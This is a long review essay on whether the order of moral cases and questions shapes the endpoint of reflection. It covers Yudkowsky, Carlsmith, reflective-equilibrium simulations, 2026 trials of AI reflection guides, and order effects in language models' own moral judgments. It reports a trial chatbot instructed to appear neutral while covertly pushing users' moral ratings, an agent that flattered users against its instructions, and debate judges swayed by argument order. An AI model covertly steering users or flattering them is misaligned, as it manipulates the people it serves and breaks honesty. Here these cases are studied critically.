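Other replies accept some imprecision. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and using a points system to settle ties, which should give an accurate ranking even if it isn't perfectly precise. Anton Tupa objected that Sobel demands a standard that even our most reliable everyday judgments don't meet. These are good answers if different orders lead to slightly different rankings, since a slightly vague definition is still useful, but they are much weaker if one order leads Ana to devote her life to her family and another leads her to leave home and paint. None of these philosophers could measure how far apart the endpoints of different orders are.

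### Extrapolated volition and spread

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on a similar ideal for humanity as a whole. It would aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. In a simple example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is to have box B, even though his decision is to take box A.

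Most questions are harder to extrapolate than this, and Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be uncertain or hard to trust:

- Spread is how far the extrapolation could go in different directions. A person might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or might have a 30% chance of wanting one.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
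- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

Spread can arise because the outcome is truly random, because it depends on something unknown, or because nobody could do the calculation in practice. Better information or a faster computer would reduce the last two kinds. A person's wish to become better can reduce or increase spread. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person, which would remove the spread. But if he hasn't decided what kind of person to become, that uncertainty can affect thousands of other choices.

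When the future course of humanity shows significant spread, Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also thinks it should require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle together become too great, he wants the system to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

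Dependence on the order of moral cases would be a source of spread, though Yudkowsky doesn't discuss it. If Ana would accept the doctrine of double effect after one careful sequence of cases and reject it after another, and nothing about her settles which sequence she will follow, then there is spread in her extrapolated view. A system that picked one sequence and reported the result as her volition would hide that spread.

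The amount of spread is harder to determine. To say that Ana has a 70% chance of accepting the doctrine, someone must decide which sequences count as careful reflection and how likely each one is. Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better. He answers questions of this kind by saying that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish. That works if people have settled wishes about how to reflect, but those wishes might depend on order too.

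He also gives a stricter rule for people helping their friends. They shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree with, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. This rule limits what a helper can do in the name of Fred's future self, but it doesn't remove the influence of order, since what Fred readily agrees with today may depend on what he heard first.

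### Carlsmith on path dependence

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. He thought it quite possible that learning the same facts, reading the same novels and having the same experiences in a different order would leave someone with very different values. Ordinary lives often seem to work this way, as when a new partner introduces someone to books and friends that shape what that person later cares about.

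Having all the facts might not stop order from affecting where reflection ends. The view Carlsmith was examining usually goes with the idea, associated with David Hume, that people can learn from facts how to get what they want but not what to want for its own sake. If that's right, someone torn between two values could learn every fact and still be torn. She would have to settle the conflict in some other way, and an earlier experience could determine which value she chose.

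One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but tends to turn its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. Reading it looks like brainwashing to her now, but afterwards she would regard the change as an insight. Even if her ideal reflection must include the book, because an ideally informed person has read everything, the result may depend on when she reads it. If she reads it first, she will read every later book as an egoist, whereas she might be able to resist it if she reads it last.

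One could let people choose their own method of reflection. But Carlsmith points out that people may have no settled view about methods, and that their choice could vary with the weather, their breakfast, or the order in which they had read some books. Asking what method they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. It also isn't enough that people approve of a method after going through it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing because it taught him to value paperclips.

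Carlsmith considers two responses to the problem. The more hopeful one is that reflection converges, so the order in which people learn and think may not matter much as long as they avoid obvious mistakes. He says this would be convenient but offers no evidence that it's true.

The other answer is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. Likewise, a person's possible ideal selves might disagree about a lot and still agree that it would be a mistake to spend her life eating bricks. On this answer, Ana's destination is a range of views instead of a single one. A guide that led her outside the range would be inaccurate, but no view within it would be more accurate than another. However, the questions people want help with are often contested, and for those the range may contain opposite answers.

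A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that betting on careful reflection to always end in the same place is safe only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone with firm convictions can lose a great deal by handing them over to a process whose result depends on accidents. Some people might argue that the bet is safe for everyone, because following reflection is right if it converges, and every endpoint is as good as any other if it doesn't.

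Carlsmith doubts that any idealised self has the final say. He prefers to treat these hypothetical selves as possible advisers, and the actual person has to choose among them. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, so even knowing exactly where every sequence leads wouldn't settle which one Ana should follow.

### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Arguments like these don't show how often reflection would lead to different endpoints. Philosophers have started to examine this with computer models of reflective equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a moral topic as a set of sentences with known logical relations. An agent starts by accepting some of these sentences, its commitments, and looks for a theory, a consistent set of principles, that accounts for them. A formula scores each combination of commitments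 and theory:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness measures how closely the agent has kept to its initial commitments. The weights on these three measures, a, s and f, add up to 1. The agent finds the theory that scores best with its present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Because the score never falls and the number of combinations of theory and commitments is finite, the process always ends, but not always with the same combination.

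One example contains two principles, P and Q, and five specific claims. P implies claims 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts claim 4. Q implies claims 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts claim 2. The agent starts by accepting all five claims. It can adopt P and give up claims 4 and 5, or adopt Q and give up claims 1 and 2. Both positions get the same score, and no other position does better. The computer chooses randomly between equally good steps, and those choices determine which position it reaches. If the agent instead starts by rejecting claim 4, the position with P scores highest.

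All the sentences are available from the beginning, so the model doesn't test the order of cases, but it does suggest how reflection could reduce an order effect. Its agent looks for the best overall fit and can give up any commitment, including the earliest, whereas in List's model someone who accepts two of three incompatible claims has to reject whichever one comes last. If one position clearly fits best, it makes no difference which claim the agent thought of first. But order could still influence the agent's initial commitments. Someone who has just judged Push may start out thinking that it's wrong to flip the switch, and faithfulness gives that verdict some weight throughout.

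Andreas Freivogel used the same model in 2023 to study whether reflective equilibrium leads people to agree. In his small trolley example, the agent starts with three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and a bystander must not push someone in front of it. The only available principle is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing somebody. With the weights he used, the agent adopts the principle and gives up its verdict on diverting the trolley. The result is coherent, but it depends on which principles are available. The doctrine of double effect would have let the agent keep its verdicts on both diverting and pushing.

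For the main simulations, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and their negations, and gave each set two random starting points. He focused on full equilibria, where the position has the best possible score and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 |
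| Of these, starting points that led to only one | 10,440 (77%) |
| Pairs of starting points that each led to only one full equilibrium | 2,444 |
| Of these, pairs that led to the same one | 648 (27%) |

About a quarter of the starting points that reached a full equilibrium could lead to more than one, even with the same logical relations, initial commitments and weights. These differences came entirely from ties. Two agents who started from different commitments usually ended in different places.

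Reflection did bring them closer. Only 7% of pairs had commitments that could all be true together at the start, compared with 31% at the end. In a separate set of simulations, Freivogel tried every possible starting point for each of 30 random structures. Typically, about 870 starting points led to only 22 different full equilibria. Yet in every structure, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several positions, but far from every position.

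These percentages don't estimate how often people would agree, because the sentences had no content and the starting points were random, whereas people share much more than random agents do. People also face many more than seven questions, which Freivogel expects to create more opportunities for ties. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model. The results depended so much on the set-up that the two could draw no general conclusion about which version performs best. In all four, a rather low share of the endpoints were full equilibria.

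### When cases arrive one at a time

The model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) is closer to a conversation with a reflection guide, because its agents consider cases one by one. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYNY. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which another acceptable case can differ from the central one. Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change the central case or the tolerance.

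Order can determine the outcome in this model. Suppose an agent's central case is YYYY, its rule tolerates one difference, and it prefers to resolve conflicts by changing the central case. It has intuitions that YYNN and NNYY are each acceptable. If YYNN comes first, the agent can accept it by moving the central case to YYYN. But no central case is within one difference of both YYNN and NNYY, so when NNYY arrives, the agent has to give up its second intuition and reject NNYY. In the opposite order, it accepts NNYY and rejects YYNN.

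Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents who reflected without talking to one another. When the agents started with different rules, they ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. They converged much more when they shared a starting rule, intuitions, ways of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, and an order of cases. Even then they could diverge, because an agent sometimes chose a different way to resolve a conflict and the consequences accumulated. They diverged more when they saw the cases in different orders.

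Having more intuitions also made agents diverge more, because in this model each intuition can conflict with the rule, and each conflict gives agents another chance to take different paths. This is surprising if one thinks of intuitions as evidence that should bring people together.

The model probably exaggerates the influence of order on ideal reflection, because its agents never change their verdict on a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this simplification to ensure that every agent would reach an equilibrium, and they argue that an equilibrium should be harder to reach in real reflection. That may be true, but an agent who could change its first verdict might also undo the effect of having met that case first. In the YYNN example, it could compare both cases and keep the one it felt more strongly about, whichever came first. The model also leaves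 out conversation between agents, which the researchers expect would help agents agree.

Beisbart and colleagues let agents reconsider everything but give them all the sentences at once, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter introduce cases gradually but don't let agents reconsider. So we can't yet tell from these models how much order would matter to someone who met cases one at a time and could return to any of them. But the models do give good reason to doubt that requiring coherence is enough on its own to produce a single endpoint.

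### What moral realists and anti-realists can say about sequence

Suppose the order of questions would change where some people end up, even after ideal reflection. Whether this means one of the sequences went wrong depends partly on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone would conclude after reflection. The philosopher David Enoch compares ideal conditions for judgment with making sure that a watch has a charged battery. Charging the battery helps the watch show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no reason of this kind to charge it. For a realist, careful reflection can likewise be better or worse at finding the truth. If the doctrine of double effect is true, a sequence of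 questions that leads someone to accept it has brought them closer to the truth than one that leads them to reject it. When two sequences lead to contradictory answers, at least one answer is wrong.

A realist can therefore say that a guide is accurate or inaccurate, but has no easy way to measure its accuracy. Comparing several sequences of questions can show that they lead to different answers, but not which answer is right. Even if they all lead to the same answer, it could be wrong, since every sequence might preserve the same prejudice. Some philosophers connect truth and convergence more closely. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter read him, Michael Smith holds that moral realism can be true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view. If so, a lasting effect of order on their views would be evidence against realism itself, not just against some of the sequences.

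Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths. Many of them can accept that Ana has several equally good endpoints, each of which she would endorse if she reached it. If so, a guide couldn't choose the wrong one among them. But anti-realists can still say that a guide has guided Ana badly if it misleads her about the facts, leaves her with contradictory views, brings her to a conclusion that no careful sequence would support, or uses a method that she would object to.

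The choice of sequence still matters, because Ana's endpoints may be equally good and yet support opposite actions, such as continuing to care for her father at home or moving him into a care home. An anti-realist may have more reason than a realist to worry about who chooses the sequence. If there is a moral truth, a guide that knew which sequences tend to lead towards it could defend its choice much as a good teacher defends a syllabus. If there isn't, and Ana's own standards don't favour one sequence over another, the guide has no such defence for settling a question that was still open for her.

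## Trials in which people reflect with an AI system

The order experiments don't show whether talking to a reflection guide weakens or strengthens carry-over. In 2026, several teams published randomized trials in which people thought through moral, political or personal questions with an AI system. The trials give good evidence that these conversations change opinions, sometimes for weeks, but very little evidence about how much of the change depends on the order of the questions.

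### A neutral guide before a group discussion

The largest of these trials is the one by Li and colleagues, whose system may not argue for or against a policy. It involved 1,173 people in the United States. Each read a neutral primer on one of three policies: police use of live facial recognition in public, a work requirement for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They rated their agreement from 1 to 7 and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

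- In the AI condition, they talked to the system, which the researchers call a reflector.
- In the written condition, they answered three questions alone: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason.
- In the control condition, they watched an unrelated video.

Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes in a group of three, and rated it a third time. Each of the 391 groups had members from only one condition. The reflector served much the same aims as the written questions, but it selected its own questions and their timing. It also had access to each user's first rating.

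The trial's main purpose was to improve the discussions. A language model scored them on criteria such as how fully people justified their demands and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had written alone. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed. The same model also ran the reflector, but its scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores on a sample of 108 messages.

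For the question of steering, the changes in people's ratings matter more:

| | AI reflector | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating after reflection | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change after reflection, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from first rating to last, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

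The averages ignore direction, so a rise of one point and a fall of one point both count as 1. Some of the movement is noise, since 17.4% of people changed their rating after watching an irrelevant video. But the reflector made more people reconsider, though the difference disappeared once everyone had talked to two other people.

### Does equal total change rule out steering?

Li and colleagues infer from the last row of the table that the reflector does not systematically steer or over-influence people, but the row supports this less strongly than it appears to. They present the inference cautiously, adding that a change of opinion may reflect either good thinking or unwanted influence.

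Two conditions can have the same average size of change even if everyone in one moves up a point while half the people in the other move up a point and half move down. Li and colleagues also report that the direction of change didn't differ between conditions. On average, people moved against facial recognition and the work requirement by about a third of a point each, and their views on broadcasting didn't change. This is better evidence, and it makes a strong push for or against a policy unlikely. But an average across users can't detect a guide that moves one user towards a policy and another away from it, depending on which consideration it raises first. Because the reflector adapts its questions to each user, any effect of sequence could easily take this form.

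Another problem is that the last rating came after a group discussion, whereas someone who consults a guide at home usually stops where these participants gave their second rating. At that point the reflector's users had changed the most. Li and colleagues suggest that the reflector brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. This fits the finding that the control group changed more during the discussion (0.70 points, against 0.55), although two groups can change by the same amount and still end up with different judgments.

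More fundamentally, the trial compared a guide with no guide. To detect steering, it would have needed to compare guides that made different choices.

One published conversation shows how hard it is to tell whether the reflector's questions changed a participant's view. The participant slightly favoured the Medicaid work requirement, reasoning that people who want help from the government should be happy to contribute to society. Later the participant said that health is the greatest source of wealth. The reflector asked how the principle about contributing fits with people possibly needing to be healthy before they can work. The participant found this "somewhat circular", told the group that the policy might unfairly hurt people with health problems, and ended up neutral. The reflector's question was fair and used the participant's own words, but a question about people who are able to work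 and choose not to would also have been fair, and might have strengthened the original view. The participant's rating changed only after the group discussion, so the reflector may have had no effect on it.

One result from the trial hints that the choice of questions matters. Of the people who wrote alone, 41.7% admitted that they lacked knowledge about the policy, compared with 21.5% of those who used the reflector. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the written instructions always asked about gaps in knowledge, while the reflector asked only when it judged the question useful. People who admitted a gap then rated their understanding of the policy lower, so by skipping the question, the reflector may have left some users more confident than they would otherwise have been. This is the closest the trial comes to comparing two sets of questions, but the researchers did the analysis after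 the fact, and people may simply admit more in an essay than in a chat.

It also isn't clear how the results would carry over to moral dilemmas. People often already have a political position on policing or public broadcasting, and the ratings measured whether they agreed with a policy, not which principles they held.

### A chatbot told to look neutral

Most users of the reflector thought it had stayed neutral, but a trial at the University of Hong Kong gives a reason not to rely on such impressions. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each wrong, participants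 talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same wrong again. For four of the wrongs, the chatbot tried to change the rating by discussing the case. For the other four, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight wrongs again.

The persuading chatbot's instructions describe it as a dialogue coach "with neutral position", but it tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was not allowed to reveal what it was doing. It restated the event without judging it, asked for the reasons behind the rating, offered a comparison, and then introduced considerations that favoured its side, ending each turn with a question. To make people more lenient, it brought up motives, pressure and the chance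 to put things right. To make them stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm, lasting consequences and the duties of a role.

These are the average ratings for the 26 people who had data in every condition:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| No moral discussion | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

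All 47 people who came back had at least one rating that the chatbot tried to lower. In this larger group, the average rating for those wrongs fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The chatbot's instructions didn't mention punishment, and it had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the participants were unaware of the manipulation. That doesn't quite follow, because people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. But the ratings do suggest that users can't reliably tell from their impressions whether a guide has an agenda.

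### Could the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and this is also the direction in which extreme ratings tend to drift by themselves. A rating of 9 partly reflects someone's opinion and partly reflects chance, such as their mood or how they pictured the scene. When they rate the case again, the chance part will probably be less extreme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the simplest case:

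expected second rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

Suppose the average rating is 5.5 and ratings two weeks apart have a correlation of 0.75. People who first gave a 7.5 would then average 5.5 + 0.75 × 2 = 7.0 the second time, without any persuasion. This is almost exactly what happened to the ratings the chatbot tried to lower. Under the same assumptions, a rating of 3.2 would rise to only about 3.8, well short of the 4.67 in the table, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain all of that change. The control row can't show regression because it combines high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up.

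Teng and colleagues reply to this worry by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly in the five minutes between the first two ratings, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, although the evidence for the lenient direction only just reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.045).

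Regression to the mean is harder to rule out for the effect at two weeks. Over that period, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression predicts, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings shrank. To establish a lasting effect, they would need to show that the targeted ratings changed more than comparable control ratings between the first rating and the last, and they don't report that comparison. Regression could also explain the larger effect sizes at two weeks, which they interpret as persuasion that grew stronger.

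Their overall index of persuasion has a related flaw. For the wrongs the chatbot discussed, any movement in the chatbot's chosen direction counts as positive, whereas for the control wrongs, every rise counts as positive and every fall as negative. Regression therefore adds to the index for the discussed wrongs but mostly cancels out for the control wrongs.

Even the immediate effect may not be due to the chatbot's hidden aim. Nobody discussed the wrong in the control conversations, and both kinds of persuasion moved the average rating towards the middle of the scale without crossing it. A neutral conversation about both sides of a case might do the same. A trial could deal with both problems by choosing the direction of persuasion at random for each case, whatever the first rating, and adding a conversation about the case with no hidden direction.

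The trial shows that five minutes of polite questions and comparisons can change moral ratings, at least briefly. A guide with a gentle manner may therefore still be steering people. The trial can't separate the effects of sequence from those of content, because the chatbot chose both which considerations to raise and when to raise them.

### Models that reason from a moral theory

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of lasting change, because the researchers chose at random which way to push each person. They made two versions of the language model GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that morality consists in following moral rules. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being.

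In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater benefit, so it is right under utilitarianism but wrong under deontology. In the other half, a similar act doesn't produce enough benefit to justify the harm, so it is wrong under both theories. Someone who rejects the harm only in the second kind of dilemma is reasoning like a utilitarian, and someone who rejects it in both kinds is reasoning like a deontologist. A method called process dissociation uses this difference to score each person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately, so becoming more utilitarian doesn't automatically count as becoming less deontological.

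Each model strengthened the inclination it was built on and left the other roughly where it was:

| Score | Before | After talking to the model | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian model | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, deontological model | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

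Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. After two weeks, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean can't explain these differences, because it would affect both groups alike.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the arguments. That may be right, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their answers from two weeks before. New dilemmas at the last stage would have better tested whether people had adopted a way of reasoning or only a set of answers. Also, 34 of the 160 people recruited dropped out before the end.

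In the second study, 274 people judged dilemmas either with one of the models or alone. Compared with those who judged alone, users of the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination, and users of the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and wider government surveillance. A statistical analysis linked the increase in deontological inclination to less willingness to vote for all 11, but found no such link for the increase in utilitarian inclination. The models never discussed these policies, so it would be important if a conversation about dilemmas affected political views. But the analysis assumes that moral inclinations cause policy views, and the random assignment shows only that the models changed the inclinations.

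These models are much more opinionated than a reflection guide, so the study shows how far a conversation can move people when one side consistently takes a position. A guide that only asks questions would probably move them less. The order of the dilemmas does not explain the difference between the groups, because each participant saw the dilemmas in a separately randomized order.

### Choosing the next question automatically

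A guide can leave the choice of the next question to a language model, as Li and colleagues did, or follow an explicit rule. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an agent of the second kind for people facing a big personal decision, such as whether to change jobs, have a child or care for a relative. Users first write down their thoughts without help. The agent sorts these into internal thoughts (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people), experiential ones (past events) and a remainder. It also records how often the user has elaborated on each thought, and calculates how much attention each category has received:

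attention to a category = number of thoughts in it + number of elaborations on them

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to care for her father at home. She mentions three feelings and explains two of them, so internal thoughts score 3 + 2 = 5. She mentions the cost without saying more, so external thoughts score 1. She says nothing about past experience, which scores 0. At each turn, the agent chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, whether to broaden the reflection or deepen it. To broaden it, the agent would pick a prepared question from the lowest-scoring category, perhaps asking what she has seen of home care in other families. To deepen it, the agent would ask her to say more about a thought she has hardly explained, such as the cost. If she keeps giving short answers on a subject, the agent becomes less likely to return to that subject.

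The researchers tested this agent on 128 people. Half of them talked to a simpler version, which used the same language model and had the same goals in its instructions but kept no profile of the user's thoughts. Analytical words came to dominate the language of people who used the simpler version. Users of the profile-based agent used fewer of these words (by 0.51 standard deviations) and more words associated with emotion (0.35) and intuition (0.24). They were also more likely to agree that the questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut" (72%, compared with 44% of the others).

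The result about language isn't surprising, since several of the prepared questions are directly about emotions, gut feelings or past experiences. Tarvirdians and colleagues also report that a person's dominant style usually stayed dominant with their agent, whereas the simpler agent moved everyone towards analysis. But the dominant style weakened sharply with both agents. Regression to the mean could explain some of that, because the researchers grouped people by how they wrote at the start. The researchers also didn't measure people's decisions, so the trial can't show whether the agent changed them.

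Reflecti-Mate is still a useful example because its rule is open to inspection. The rule is based on the view that evenly spread attention is better than concentrated attention, which a user might reject. It also tends to leave the considerations people were least inclined to raise until later. If people give extra weight to whatever they considered last, as in the belief-adjustment model, a rule meant to produce balance could favour those considerations.

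In the simpler version, the sequence came from the model's own habits, which seem to have pushed people in a common direction even though its instructions asked for breadth. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, found a similar gap between instructions and behaviour. They analysed all 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a fixed order on a form. The agent followed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns despite being told not to flatter them, and it almost never challenged them despite being told to do so gently.

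In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who filled in the form. Nepal and colleagues suggest that repetition is the reason. The form collected each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up with the most doubts. But the doubts could also have caused the repetition, since people with more doubts would hesitate more and so get asked more often. Either way, the only way to check whether a guide followed an instruction to stay neutral is to read the transcripts.

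### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have randomized the order of a fixed set of questions or arguments within a conversation with an AI system and measured the effect on people's moral verdicts. Several studies are similar, but each differs in an important way.

The clearest evidence that order matters when AI systems supply the arguments comes from debates in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge picks one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the side defending the truth spoke first and 41% of the time, below chance, when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers hadn't tried to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. The effect is large, but the questions had correct answers and the judges were choosing a winner rather than working out their own view.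 The effect may also not always favour the first speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite earlier evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second when that side has seen the other's argument. They had both debaters write at the same time and swapped the order of the arguments to cancel out order effects, so their own trial wasn't designed to measure them.

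Other studies do not isolate the effect of question order in a conversation. The chatbot in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) chose each argument strategically for 126 people and at random for 119, which changed both which arguments people read and when they read them. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) varied the order in which people saw search results and heard an AI-generated podcast. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) varied how demanding a chatbot's questions were before people made a decision.

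Lyu and colleagues randomized the order of the dilemmas that people discussed with their models, but as a precaution, and their published analysis doesn't examine the effect of order. Someone could reanalyse their data to see whether verdicts depended on what came before. But with 20 dilemmas in random order, only about one person in 20 would discuss a particular dilemma immediately before another particular one, or about three people in each group of the first study. A reanalysis would have to combine many pairs and could easily miss an effect like that of Push on judgments of Switch.

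The technology to randomize question order already exists. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI systems that conduct interviews by voice, describes one that administered a 123-question survey and could randomize the order of both questions and answers. Isolating the effect of order is harder, because a guide responds to its users. If Ana condemns pushing and Ben approves of flipping the switch, the guide will follow up differently, and they will have read different material as well as seen the questions in a different order. The guide's replies may also vary because the language model's own judgments depend on order.

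To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give everyone the same cases and main questions, in the same words, and randomize only the order. Between them, the AI guide could ask people to clarify what they meant but could not introduce new considerations, and the researchers would check the transcripts to confirm this. In a less artificial version, they would let the guide talk freely with one person, then present the considerations it raised to a second person in a different order. This works only for considerations that make sense without the first person's answers.

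Participants should judge every case again at the end, to separate an ordering effect from an updating effect, and once more two weeks later, to see whether any difference lasts. The order of the questions at the end should either be the same for everybody or vary independently of the order in the conversation.

To find out what the guide contributes, the trial would need two more groups who read the same material on a plain page, one in each order. With Switch and Push as the cases:

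effect of the guide = (Switch rating after Push first − after Switch first, with the guide) − (the same difference on the page)

A negative number would mean that the guide reduces the order effect, and a positive number would mean that the guide amplifies it. This comparison requires many more people than an ordinary order experiment. If order shifts ratings by half a standard deviation, as it did in some of the legal cases, about 125 people split between two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. To have the same chance of detecting that a guide halves the shift, researchers would need about 2,000 people across four groups. That is more than Li and colleagues recruited, but a large laboratory could easily recruit that many.

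A fifth group could use a guide that chooses its own order from the same list. If its users' final judgments differed on average from those of people who got a random order, the guide's choices would be steering them, regardless of its instructions. But the averages could still match if the guide moved different users in opposite directions. To detect that, the researchers would have to record which sequences the guide chose for which users, and then give similar users different sequences.

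## Tests of whether language models' own moral judgments depend on order

In a typical reflection guide, a language model decides what to ask next and how to sum up what the user has said. If the model's own judgments depend on order, the order of the cases can influence the user both through the user's reaction to them and through the guide's. Suppose a guide discusses Push with Ana before Switch, and this makes the model more inclined to treat flipping the switch as killing. Even without stating a verdict, the guide may then follow up with the organ transplant case instead of a case about rescuing the larger group, and its summary may give more space to her doubts.

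Researchers have reordered several different things in tests of language models, and it's easy to mix them up:

- **Option order.** The case stays the same and the possible answers swap places, as when "Yes or No" becomes "No or Yes".
- **Pair order.** Two cases appear in one prompt and swap places.
- **Carry-over.** The model judges a case after earlier turns of a conversation, which may include its own verdicts on other cases.

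Carry-over is the closest to the human experiments and to a conversation with a guide, but there is more evidence about option order.

### The order of the answer options

In 2024, some models already gave fairly consistent answers when the order of the options was reversed. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, a woman finds out that her brother is cheating on his wife, and can either urge him to confess or keep his secret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, chose the same action in both orders 96.1% of the time. When the researchers also asked whether the first action was better than the second, again in both orders, all four answers agreed in only 82.7% of the dilemmas. Rewording the question seems to have changed the model's answers more than reordering the options did.

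Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four older OpenAI models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, 100 times for each version of the prompt. Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" in the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's share of yes answers from 100% to 88% and raised o3's from 86% to 94%. GPT-4o stayed at 14% and o3-mini at 100%. Rewording the question affected GPT-4o much more. It mostly refused or hedged when asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), but said yes 99% of the time when asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

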